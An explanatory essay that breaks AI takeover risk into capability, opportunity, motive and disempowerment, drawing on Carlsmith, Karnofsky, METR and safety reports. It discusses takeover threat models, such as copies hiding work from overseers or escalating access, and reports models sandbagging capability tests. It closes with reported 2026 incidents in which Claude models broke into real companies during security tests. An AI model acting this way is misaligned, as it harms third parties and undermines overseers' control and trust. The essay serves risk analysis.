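# AI takeover: capability, opportunity, motive and actual disempowerment

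## Four claims about AI takeover and how they differ

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize power and humanity loses control of its future. Experts disagree sharply about whether to take the idea seriously, including the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award. As the philosopher Adam Bales notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Yann LeCun has called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton think the threat is real enough to worry about.

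The phrase "risk of takeover" covers at least four claims: that AI systems could be capable of disempowering humanity, that they could have the opportunity, that they could have a motive to try, and that lasting disempowerment could actually happen. People who disagree about the risk may agree on three of these claims, so it helps to know which one they dispute.

### One data centre, changed one fact at a time

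Suppose a company uses an AI system to run its data centres. Before installing it, the company's engineers built a replica of one site, gave the system an administrator's password and told it to lock the staff out, which it did in an afternoon. The test showed that the system is capable of taking over a data centre. It lacks the opportunity, because it has no administrator's password for the real sites, and it lacks a motive, because taking them over would serve none of its goals. The staff are still in charge, so no actual disempowerment has occurred.

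Now a contractor leaves an administrator's password in a maintenance log that the system reads every night. The system's skills and goals have not changed, but it has gained an opportunity. It reads the log, does not use the password, and keeps adjusting the cooling.

In the next case, the system has a different goal. The developer has trained it to maximise the number of jobs completed, and the company plans to switch off half the machines for a month of repairs. Locking the staff out would keep the count high, but the system has a motive to try only if trying would serve its goal better than the best alternative. If a polite request to postpone the repairs would probably work, and a lock-out would probably end with the staff wiping the system, the request serves the goal better.

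Suppose an AI system tries to seize a company's data centres and locks everyone out. If an electrician cuts the power and the company regains control within hours, there has been an attempt but no lasting loss. If the electrician fails and the company never gets its machines back, that is a disaster for the company, but courts, armies, power stations and everyone else's data centres remain under human control. For humanity to lose control, something like this would have to succeed at the scale of a civilisation.

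Other combinations are possible too. An older, weaker system that reads the leaked password has an opportunity but lacks the capability to use it. If a company is careful with its passwords, a job-counting system there has a motive but no opportunity.

### The four definitions

Capability is what a system could do if it had the necessary access and tried. The replica test measured capability because the engineers supplied both the access and the instruction.

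Opportunity is the access, resources and gaps in other people's defences that let a system use its capability in its actual circumstances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the research, contrasts a system that has access to cloud computing with a customer-service chatbot. The first may be able to create new computing resources or copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The chatbot has no such openings, even if it runs on the same model.

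Capability and opportunity sometimes overlap. A system that is good at deception might persuade an employee to hand over a password, and its capability would then have created its opportunity. It usually matters little which of the two this case is counted under, as long as it isn't counted under both.

Claims about motive rely on the terms "agent" and "objective". *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which sets out a six-premise case for concern, loosely describes agents as things that pursue objectives, guided by models of the world. For example, a person who wants to visit New York buys a ticket, checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. An AI agent is software that works similarly. It takes a task, plans the steps, uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and adjusts when something fails. Its objective is the result its planning aims at,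 and none of this requires the software to have feelings.

An AI's objective also doesn't have to be the one its developers intended. The 2026 safety report describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training because both objectives led to the same behavior.

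That agent is an example of misalignment, which for Carlsmith means unintended behaviour caused by a problem with a system's objectives. A trading program that tries to make money but misjudges a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned, because its objective is the right one. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation. Carlsmith admits to having no rigorous way of telling the two apart in every case, which matters for anyone interpreting a test.

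Motive is whatever in a system's goals and incentives would lead it to attempt a takeover rather than take its best alternative. It differs from misalignment. Carlsmith imagines a misaligned system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should supply. That could do a lot of harm, but the system isn't trying to acquire anything or to stop people from correcting it. Conversely, a system might set out to undermine human control because a person told it to, a possibility the 2026 safety report also covers. That system has a motive even though it is doing exactly what its user intended.

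Disempowerment is the lasting loss, by nearly all humans, of the power to steer their collective future. This is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement. Bales distinguishes disenfranchisement from domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do, and from incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves. Bales complains that much of the writing on takeover argues only that AI systems might gain vast power, as if human disempowerment followed automatically.

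AI takeover is disempowerment caused by AI systems seizing power. Bales mentions two other routes to disempowerment. A group of people could use AI to seize power over everyone else, or widespread AI could make the world too complicated for humans to understand and shape. Neither requires an AI system with a motive of its own. Official reports mostly use a different term, "loss of control", for a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Loss of control can be much smaller than a takeover, since a single system that nobody can shut down would count.

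### Where the scheme comes from

The idea of dividing a danger into these parts is much older than AI. Rossmo (2021), in *Dissecting a Criminal Investigation*, calls motive, means and opportunity the "three classic crime requirements" and matches them to the questions detectives ask about a suspect: why (motive), what and how (means), and where and when (opportunity).

A detective usually starts with a crime that has already happened and uses the three requirements to assess a list of suspects. People who assess AI risk start with the suspect, and the crime may never occur. Even in a criminal case, meeting the three requirements doesn't prove guilt, which Rossmo says takes a witness, a confession or physical evidence.

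The other difference is in the meaning of "motive". In a detective story, it can mean any reason to commit the crime. Plenty of shop assistants have the key to the till and would gain from emptying it, but leave the money alone because they would rather keep their jobs and their self-respect. A stricter notion from behavioural science is more useful for prediction. *The behaviour change wheel* (Michie, van Stralen and West, 2011) presents a framework for designing efforts to change behaviour, centred on a model in which any behaviour requires capability, opportunity and motivation. *Ethical preparedness in health research and care* explains that, in this model, the motivation has to exceed the motivation to do other things.

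Scholars of international conflict have traditionally used a two-part version, in which a threat is capability combined with hostile intent. On this view, a well-armed ally is less of a threat than an equally well-armed enemy. This version doesn't treat opportunity separately. Perhaps that matters little between states, since an army can often make its own way to the border, but software has only the access that somebody grants it or that it finds.

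Writing on AI has used both versions. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that the likelihood of active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control, depends mainly on two factors: future capabilities and whether systems would use them. It treated the deployment environment as something that affects how much capability a system would need. The 2026 edition adds a third factor, a deployment environment in which systems "have or can gain the access and opportunity to cause harm". This seems like an improvement, because a company can check whether it has left a password exposed without first settling how capable its AI system is.

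*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on criminology and splits the problem into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. Monitoring evasion differs somewhat from opportunity because it describes how well a model slips past a monitor, which depends mostly on the model, whereas opportunity depends on the model's surroundings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses the terms means, motive and opportunity and applies them to agents working inside AI companies.

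The triad also appears in Carlsmith's report, in a reply to the objection that most humans plan strategically but don't spend their lives grabbing power, so we have little reason to expect it of AI. Carlsmith answers that power-seeking arises from "the specific interaction between an agent's capabilities, objectives, and circumstances". Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, but won't devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company because the expected return on the effort is too low.

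The person and the wish for money are the same in both cases, but the money is easier to get in one of them. Carlsmith's "circumstances" therefore determine whether an agent has an opening and also affect whether an attempt is worth making. Carlsmith lists some things that now hold people back, including peers of roughly equal ability, laws, social pressure, physical limits and ethical constraints. An AI system's situation might differ on several of these at once.

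### Conditional probability

The parts affect one another, so multiplying separate estimates of each can give a badly wrong answer. Conditional probability accounts for this dependence. It is the probability of one claim assuming another is true, written P(A | B) and read as "the probability of A given B".

Suppose 100 companies each have a data centre run by an AI system. At 20 of them, the system can get an administrator's password. Ten of the 100 systems have goals that would favour locking people out if they had the chance. Five of those ten are among the 20 that can get a password, perhaps because systems with such goals search through more files.

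The probability that a randomly chosen system has the motive is 10 in 100, or 10%. Given that a password is within reach, it is 5 in 20, or 25%. To find how often opportunity and motive occur together, multiply the probability of opportunity by the probability of motive given opportunity:

20% × 25% = 5%

That matches the count of five companies in 100. Using the overall 10% probability of motive instead would give 2% and miss more than half of the dangerous cases. The order also matters, because the probability of motive given opportunity is 25%, while the probability of opportunity given motive is 5 in 10, or 50%. Carlsmith writes every premise after the first as conditional on the earlier ones.

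### Separate evidence, remedies and dates

Capability, opportunity and motive each require different evidence. Engineers can test capability as they did with the replica, by giving the system access and asking it to do the worst it can. To assess opportunity, they have to check who at the company holds which passwords, what the system may do without approval, and who reads the logs. For motive, researchers usually measure propensity, or how often a system behaves in a given way when it is able to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats capabilities and propensities as separate objects of study, and *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on measuring power-seeking in AI models, holds that loss of control requires both.

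Evidence about one claim sometimes bears on another. The 2026 safety report describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. A low score might therefore mean that a model lacks a skill or that it has a reason to hide it. Lasting disempowerment is harder still to assess, because there is nothing to observe beforehand. Huang and colleagues point out that even loss of control is fully observable only after it has happened, when it may be too late to act.

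The remedies differ as well. Carlsmith divides the challenge of preventing misaligned power-seeking into controlling objectives, controlling capabilities and controlling circumstances. In the data centre, changing the leaked password takes a few minutes and protects the company whatever the system's goals are. Fixing the goals means retraining the system, and the 2026 safety report calls alignment an open scientific problem. Restricting access therefore looks easier, but the report also warns that companies may face pressure to cut back on such safeguards when they are costly or slow to develop. The electrician at the breaker helps only after every other protection has failed.

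Finally, the parts can become true at different times, and can stop being true. Suppose the data-centre system gains the skill to lock out the staff through a software update in March. The contractor leaks the password in June, and the company changes it in July. In September the developer retrains the system and accidentally gives it the job-counting goal, just as the company schedules its repairs. A forecast in January that AI would be able to seize the data centres by spring would have been right, even though the company still had them at Christmas. If the contractor had leaked the password in October instead, the company might have lost them.

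## The capability to disempower humanity

Locking the staff out of one data centre takes some skill with networks and passwords. Disempowering humanity would take far more capability, and researchers disagree on how much more. Some set a low threshold so as not to miss any system worth worrying about, while others set a high one and describe AI so strong that nobody could stop it.

### The three properties of an APS system

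Carlsmith sets a fairly low bar. The six-premise argument is about APS systems, which have three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when performed at a high level. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. A program that beats every chess grandmaster doesn't qualify, because winning at chess brings little power. A system that outperforms the best human hackers could qualify even if it were bad at most other tasks. A collection of smaller programs also counts as a system if together they automate the tasks more or less fully.

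Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's example is a person working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. Pulling a hand off a hot stove is more like a reflex. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, counts because it uses a model of the game to choose moves that lead to a win. Carlsmith thinks various self-driving cars count too. Thermostats and forest fires don't, although a fire quite reliably brings about a certain outcome. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, is an uncertain case because it carries out long, flexible strategies, but it is unclear how far it chooses them by predicting their consequences.

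A model that only writes out plans isn't an agentic planner either. A language model asked for an excellent business plan will produce one, but it hasn't chosen those words in order to make a business succeed. Carlsmith allows that even a system that can only answer questions might be an agentic planner, but it would have to choose its answers because of what they would bring about.

A system has strategic awareness if the models it uses to plan are broad enough to predict the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. Such a system could predict, about as well as a human can, what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go. Self-driving cars probably lack it too. As Carlsmith understands them, they combine route planning with short-term predictions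 of what other road users will do, and neither is much use for reasoning about power. A language model might contain a great deal of information about power and still lack strategic awareness, if it didn't use that information to plan.

In 2021, Carlsmith judged that existing AI systems lacked planning, awareness or both. Software agents that plan and use tools have since become common, so his examples now illustrate the definitions better than they describe current systems.

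### Why these are abilities and not yet a motive

A system that plans and is strategically aware can work out what it would gain by stopping people from switching it off. It may not want to stop them, just as a bank's head of security can know exactly how to rob the vault without wanting to. Whether the system would prefer to resist shutdown depends on its objectives, and the APS definition puts very few conditions on those. They needn't be long-term or stay the same from one situation to the next. A system might plan only after someone gives it a task and have no goals between tasks.

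The two properties do bear on motive, which is why Carlsmith includes them. The argument that power is useful for most goals gives a reason to expect power-seeking only in systems that can recognize that usefulness. AlphaGo might well win more games with more computing power, but it can't represent this, so it will never seek more. A system with planning and awareness could have this motive, but need not.

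### Necessary and sufficient thresholds

A capability threshold is necessary for danger if no system below it is dangerous, and sufficient if every system above it is dangerous. Being able to swim is necessary for swimming the English Channel but not sufficient, since many people who can swim could not make it across.

Carlsmith admits that the APS threshold is closer to a necessary condition than a sufficient one. Carlsmith deliberately includes weaker systems, some of which might not be much of a threat alone or even all together. Carlsmith has never come across a good threshold that is both necessary and sufficient, and doubts that one exists. The 65% estimate that APS systems will be possible and affordable before 2070 therefore covers systems that would lose any contest with humanity as well as systems that might win one.

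The bar is low partly because it compares AI with "the best humans". Carlsmith points out that a system could outperform the best individual workers, even by a wide margin, without outperforming the best organisations with the best technology, including AI that is on their side. Suppose a system finds software flaws faster than any hacker. To attack a large bank, it would still have to get past a security department, backups, lawyers and perhaps the bank's own AI tool that looks for the same flaws. Organisations are good at work that many people can do in parallel, but they still depend on human abilities, and a group made up entirely of AI systems would not.

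### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a much higher standard, which he called a decisive strategic advantage. This is a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let its holder take complete control of the world, so it is by definition enough to disempower humanity. Either an AI or a government could hold such an advantage.

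Having a decisive strategic advantage is also different from using it. From 1945 until 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This may not have been a decisive strategic advantage, since the country had few bombs at first, but the American government never tried to use its monopoly to take over the world.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay by Holden Karnofsky on the blog Cold Takes, recaps Bostrom's picture of how an AI system might get far ahead of humans. The system does its own AI research and becomes far more capable as a result. It can then hack into software across the world, manipulate people, get rich quickly, and design weapons that are cheap to build and strong enough to overpower armies. It also plans well enough to avoid attempting anything that humans might detect and stop. Many people find this long list of superhuman skills hard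 to take seriously.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky argues that none of those superhuman skills is necessary. He supposes that, "for some weird reason", humans keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. Even if each system were only about as able as a human working remotely from a computer, Karnofsky thinks humanity would be in trouble because there could be so many systems.

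The reason is that developers need far more computing to train a model than to run it. Adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. Dividing one by the other gives the total running time that the same amount of computing would buy:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

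The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky compares this number with the US armed forces, including reserves, which the copies would outnumber by more than a hundred to one, and with the world's working-age population, where the copies would equal between 5% and 10% of the total. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each computer.

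The estimate depends entirely on the ratio between the two costs. If that ratio were ten times smaller, there would be 30 million copies, still more than ten times the US armed forces. A more serious worry is that outnumbering people might not be enough to win, since people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky replies that the AIs could recruit human allies to rent property and servers, or make a company's machines look busy with ordinary work while using them for something else. From there, he argues, they could build up enough military equipment to win, though he calls these scenarios "necessarily speculative". The arithmetic makes it believable that AIs could outnumber any army, but the claim that they would find somewhere safe from shutdown rests on judgement.

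Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Disempowerment doesn't require any of these. Carlsmith notes that a system could gain power mainly through largely peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want. AIs too weak to win a war might therefore still be able to disempower humanity.

Karnofsky sets aside whether AIs would want to attack in his first essay. A Cold Takes post, "Why Would AI 'Aim' To Defeat Humanity?", addressed that question nearly six months later. But he also says in the first essay that anyone who accepts its argument should already be worried, because very few things could end civilisation if they tried. This seems a good reason to investigate whether AIs would have that motive before building such systems, though it doesn't show how likely they are to have it.

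### One system or many

Carlsmith argues that the risk extends beyond the single winner that Bostrom's standard suggests. Chimpanzees are disempowered even though no single human or institution rules the world. Humanity could likewise lose its power to many competing AI systems, none of which has a decisive strategic advantage.

However, if 300 million copies of an AI each follow a different customer's instructions, they aren't acting together, so it would be a mistake to treat the combined abilities of all the world's AI systems as those of one opponent. A commenter on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* finds it plausible that a powerful, unified, goal-directed agent that is wholly indifferent to other people would try to take control of humanity, but finds the outcome hard to predict if the agent isn't unified.

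Coordination depends on both ability and motive. The AI systems have to be able to communicate and agree on a plan, and each has to prefer the joint plan to what it could get otherwise. Carlsmith thinks copies of one system may coordinate and share information much better than human groups do. Systems from rival developers could work together or get in each other's way. Karnofsky assumes coordination from the start, so his argument shows what a united population of AI systems could do, but not how likely it is to unite.

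### The same system against weak and strong defences

Suppose a system can break into any network whose owner is more than a week late with security updates. If most owners are late, it can spread almost anywhere. If AI tools install every update within the hour, the same system with the same skill gets nowhere. "This system could disempower humanity" is therefore a claim about a system and a world together. (The particular passwords and permissions that a system has come under opportunity.)

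Carlsmith makes the same point about power-seeking in general, arguing that success depends on a system's absolute capability and on the strength of the opposition. The opposition is likely to improve. By the time APS systems exist, people may have much better ways of detecting and stopping bad behaviour, some of them built with AI. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay about the danger of superhuman AI, adds that vastly superhuman AIs will arrive in a world that already contains roughly human-level ones if the latter exist for several years first.

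Karnofsky doubts that humans will be safe just because many companies and governments will have AI. If the AIs have goals that differ from humans' and are willing to coordinate, the ones people rely on for defence may join the other side. Much of the disagreement about capability is therefore about whether defenders can trust their own AI systems. If they can, an attacker has to beat humans and AI combined, but each system they add that isn't trustworthy may strengthen the attacker.

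A capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for disempowering humanity is hard to find, partly because a level of skill that is more than enough against weak defences may be useless against strong ones.

### Milestones defined by ability and by effect

Some forecasts are about what AI systems will be able to do, and others are about their effects on the world. APS and superintelligence are both milestones defined by ability. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Where people want something more precise than APS, Carlsmith prefers the point at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers.

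Transformative AI is defined by its effect. Karnofsky used the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Disempowering all humans would certainly count. Carlsmith declines to start from this term because the transformation is what the argument is trying to forecast, which makes it "the result, not the cause". Similarly, defining a "town-flooding storm" does little to help a town predict whether the next storm will flood it. The town needs to know how much rain is coming and how high the river banks are.

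A system can also have an ability without having a transformative effect, if costs or laws keep it in the laboratory. AI can also be transformative without being able to disempower anyone. Carlsmith expects any APS systems to appear alongside a wide variety of other AI systems, which may have large effects of their own. If those other systems cured most diseases and automated most factories, they could well be transformative, even if none of them could plan beyond its own job.

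Carlsmith nevertheless cites Cotra's model, which gave transformative AI a probability of more than 65% by 2070, as one piece of evidence about when APS systems might be possible. That is fair as a rough guide, as long as nobody treats the two probabilities as the same. Even small changes in wording can greatly change experts' estimates. In a 2017 survey that Carlsmith also cites, experts gave a median probability of at least 30% that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2066, but 10% or less to the "full automation of labor" by the same year. Carlsmith calls these answers notably inconsistent and gives them little weight.

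### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and, for most of them, uses the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, with six runs each. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task, which has roughly this form:

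p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, b controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is one half.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published in November 2026. They conclude that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the doubling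 time of time horizons at seven months for models released since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024.

A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an AI system can work unsupervised. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length. METR found that GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project well.

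The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the exact figures. In March 2026, one model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was so wide because METR's earlier tasks had become too easy to tell the best models apart. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those human times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 12-hour horizon anywhere between about 5 and 28 hours.

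A model with a ten-hour time horizon may not be ten times as capable as one with a one-hour horizon. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* takes the more sceptical view that benchmark scores can rank models but may not show how much better one is than another.

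### From software tasks to taking power

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These fields are relevant to disempowerment because hacking is on Carlsmith's list of skills that bring power, and a system that is good at machine learning might be able to improve itself or build its successors. If the models try their best in the tests, the November results are strong evidence of progress towards advanced capability in these areas.

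The evidence is weaker outside software and research. METR describes its focus on these fields as an important limitation, since AI ability varies greatly between types of task. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different time horizons. Models are particularly weak at work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

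Ordinary office work already seems harder for AI than the benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to compare horizons on real work with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. This is mostly evidence against applying METR's results to messy work, which METR itself warns against.

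Taking over the world would be messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear success criteria. People who noticed a takeover attempt would change their defences while it was under way. The AI system might need to persuade strangers, hide its spending or get hold of factories, and coding skill would be of limited help with these. Carlsmith notes that a chip factory costs billions of dollars, and building one would be hard to hide. After taking power, the system would also have to keep it indefinitely.

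A 50% success rate on each step would give a plan with many steps poor odds. If a single failure ended the attempt, a ten-step plan would succeed about once in a thousand tries. At 80% per step, it would succeed about 11% of the time. An agent debugging software can usually try again after a mistake, but one caught moving stolen money may not get a second chance.

Time horizons could also understate the danger. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so the measure doesn't reflect how many tasks an AI can complete. Karnofsky's 300 million copies could do a lot with one-hour tasks, such as checking millions of computers for a known flaw. If a takeover could be split into short tasks, a short time horizon would be weak evidence of safety.

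Researchers can't directly test whether an AI could disempower humanity, because there is no human completion time to compare it against. Even ordinary long tasks are expensive to test. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Researchers therefore have to test parts of the ability and infer the whole from them. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists two aims that this inference depends on: finding better predictors of capabilities that could lead to loss of control, and understanding how benchmark scores relate to real-world abilities.

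## The opportunity to use that capability

An AI system with every skill on Carlsmith's list can do nothing while it is stored unused on a disk. To use those skills, it needs a computer to run on, a connection to the outside world and a weakness in the safeguards people have set up against it. Philosophers distinguished abilities from the opportunity to use them long before anyone applied the distinction to AI.

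### Ability and ableness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) contrasts a trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball with an equally good player who has no racquet and is miles from a court. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the specific ability, because only the first has everything needed to serve.

Philosophers disagree about which of these abilities is more basic. Some say a specific ability is a general ability plus some further condition, such as an opportunity. Others say having a general ability just means having the specific one across a certain range of circumstances. The first view is more practical for AI because it lets engineers check skill and access separately. The second is a useful warning that success under favorable conditions may not carry over to harder ones. Some tennis players can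 serve only on windless days and well-kept courts, and tidy tasks like METR's are similarly favorable conditions for AI.

The political philosopher Peter Morriss drew a similar distinction between "ability" and "ableness". Ability is what someone can do when the conditions are right, while ableness is what they can do in their actual conditions. A hungry person with an empty cupboard has the ability to eat but not the ableness.

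*What is Power?* (2023), a set of notes on the academic literature, quotes Morriss's example of a man who can't get out of a locked room. He is equally unable to leave whether somebody locked him in deliberately or the wind blew the door shut. Likewise, an AI system can use a working internet connection whether an engineer set it up on purpose or forgot to turn it off. A company's list of the permissions it has granted is therefore not a complete list of its AI system's opportunities.

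Morriss considers it a fallacy to reduce power to the resources someone holds. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that this isn't a fallacy if resources are measured relative to what other people have. At an auction, a bidder with $1,000 may win everything or nothing, depending on how much money the others brought. On either view, counting an AI system's dollars or processors doesn't show how much it could do with them.

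### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

The AI version of this distinction comes from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), published by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It relies on the idea of affordances, which the paper defines as the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to an AI system. The psychologist J. J. Gibson had earlier used the word for what things offer to those who might act on them, such as the edibility of an apple or the walkability of a trail.

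A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now with the affordances it has. If a system knows how to browse the web but has no internet access, browsing is one of its absolute capabilities but not one of its contextual capabilities.

A system's reachable capabilities include its contextual capabilities, plus anything it could do with further affordances it could obtain from its current situation. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, an older language model that might fail to add two six-digit numbers. If it can browse the web, it can find a calculator to add them.

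Here is how the terms apply to the data-centre system from earlier, which is skilled enough to lock out the staff if it has an administrator's password:

| The system's situation | Absolutely capable of a lock-out? | Contextually capable? | Reachably capable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved on a disk and not running | Yes | No | No |
| Running, with no way to get a password | Yes | No | No |
| Running, with an email account and a contractor who would send a password if asked nicely | Yes | No | Yes |
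| Running, with a password in the nightly log | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the email case, a weaker system with the same account might write an email so clumsy that the contractor deletes it, and so never get the password. A system's reach depends on both its starting affordances and its skill at using them to gain more. Sharkey and colleagues describe absolute capabilities and affordances as independent dimensions. They are independent when engineers are deciding what to connect the system to, but less so once it is running and can look for connections of its own.

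Developers also can't assume that a system is harmless before they release it. A model that browses the web during training has real affordances from the start. By contrast, if a model trains on a fixed collection of text, its absolute capabilities may grow enormously while its contextual capabilities hardly change, because it can only predict that text. Sharkey and colleagues therefore consider the distinction between training and deployment an imperfect guide to risk, and recommend an audit before any decision that expands a system's affordances.

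### Why people build these systems and give them access

Most AI systems get their opportunities from people who want them to be useful. An assistant needs access to email to answer it, for instance. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the more worrying example of permission to create cloud accounts and manage login details. A company might grant this so that an agent can set up servers without involving staff, but the agent can also use it to allocate computing power to itself or raise its own level of access.

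The second of Carlsmith's six premises is that people will have strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems. This isn't obvious, because much useful work seems to need neither planning nor strategic awareness. Carlsmith's examples are translating languages and classifying proteins. Specialised systems may be better for many jobs, as specialised workers are in a factory, and the risks of APS systems are a reason to build something else. Carlsmith accepts that APS systems might be an unimportant part of an automated economy.

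However, planning and awareness look useful for many tasks that people want done. Even when a task doesn't need them, the most efficient way to build a system for it may produce them anyway. They may also appear as a by-product when a system becomes sophisticated enough in other ways.

Events since 2021 favour Carlsmith's premise, at least as far as planning goes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the company, which develops the Claude models, was using autonomous agents internally on a scale its traditional access controls weren't built for. The company had good reason to know the risks and still found the agents worth using.

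Carlsmith lists competition and externalities among the main risk factors for deploying dangerous systems. An externality here is a harm that falls on someone other than whoever causes it. If a company gives an agent broad permissions, the company gets all the benefit of the time saved, but strangers may bear much of the damage when something goes wrong. A more careful rival might lose customers without making the world much safer.

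Another of the risk factors is the number of actors involved. Suppose 20 companies run equally dangerous systems, and each has a 5% chance of leaving a serious opening in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The real chances won't be independent, since companies use much of the same software and copy one another's habits. But even if every company is quite careful, there could still be an opening somewhere in most years.

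### Resources, machines and helpers

Carlsmith loosely defines power as anything that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. Money and computing power both fit this definition well, and the AIs Karnofsky describes would use them to multiply. Publishing a model's weights also gives it more opportunities, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run it and decide what to connect it to.

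Automating infrastructure can give an AI system new opportunities even if the AI itself doesn't change. For example, a hacker can do far more to a factory whose valves are controlled over a network than to one where workers turn them by hand. Carlsmith notes more generally that the power a given skill confers can shift dramatically as society and technology change.

People can also give AI systems opportunities. *The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends allowing for the possibility that advanced systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances. Manipulation may not be necessary, since people also hand over passwords for money, because they agree with the cause, or because the request looks routine.

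How much this matters depends on whether the system seeks more power than it has. Carlsmith's misaligned grid controller doesn't, so the harm it can do is easier to limit. A company can get a fair idea of the worst case for such a system from its contextual capabilities. If a system does seek power, the company needs to know its reachable capabilities, which are much harder to list.

### The break-ins of 2026

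Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests.

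Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases on 30 July. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and attacked that instead. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.

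In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The company also published a much longer assessment of how the models had behaved.

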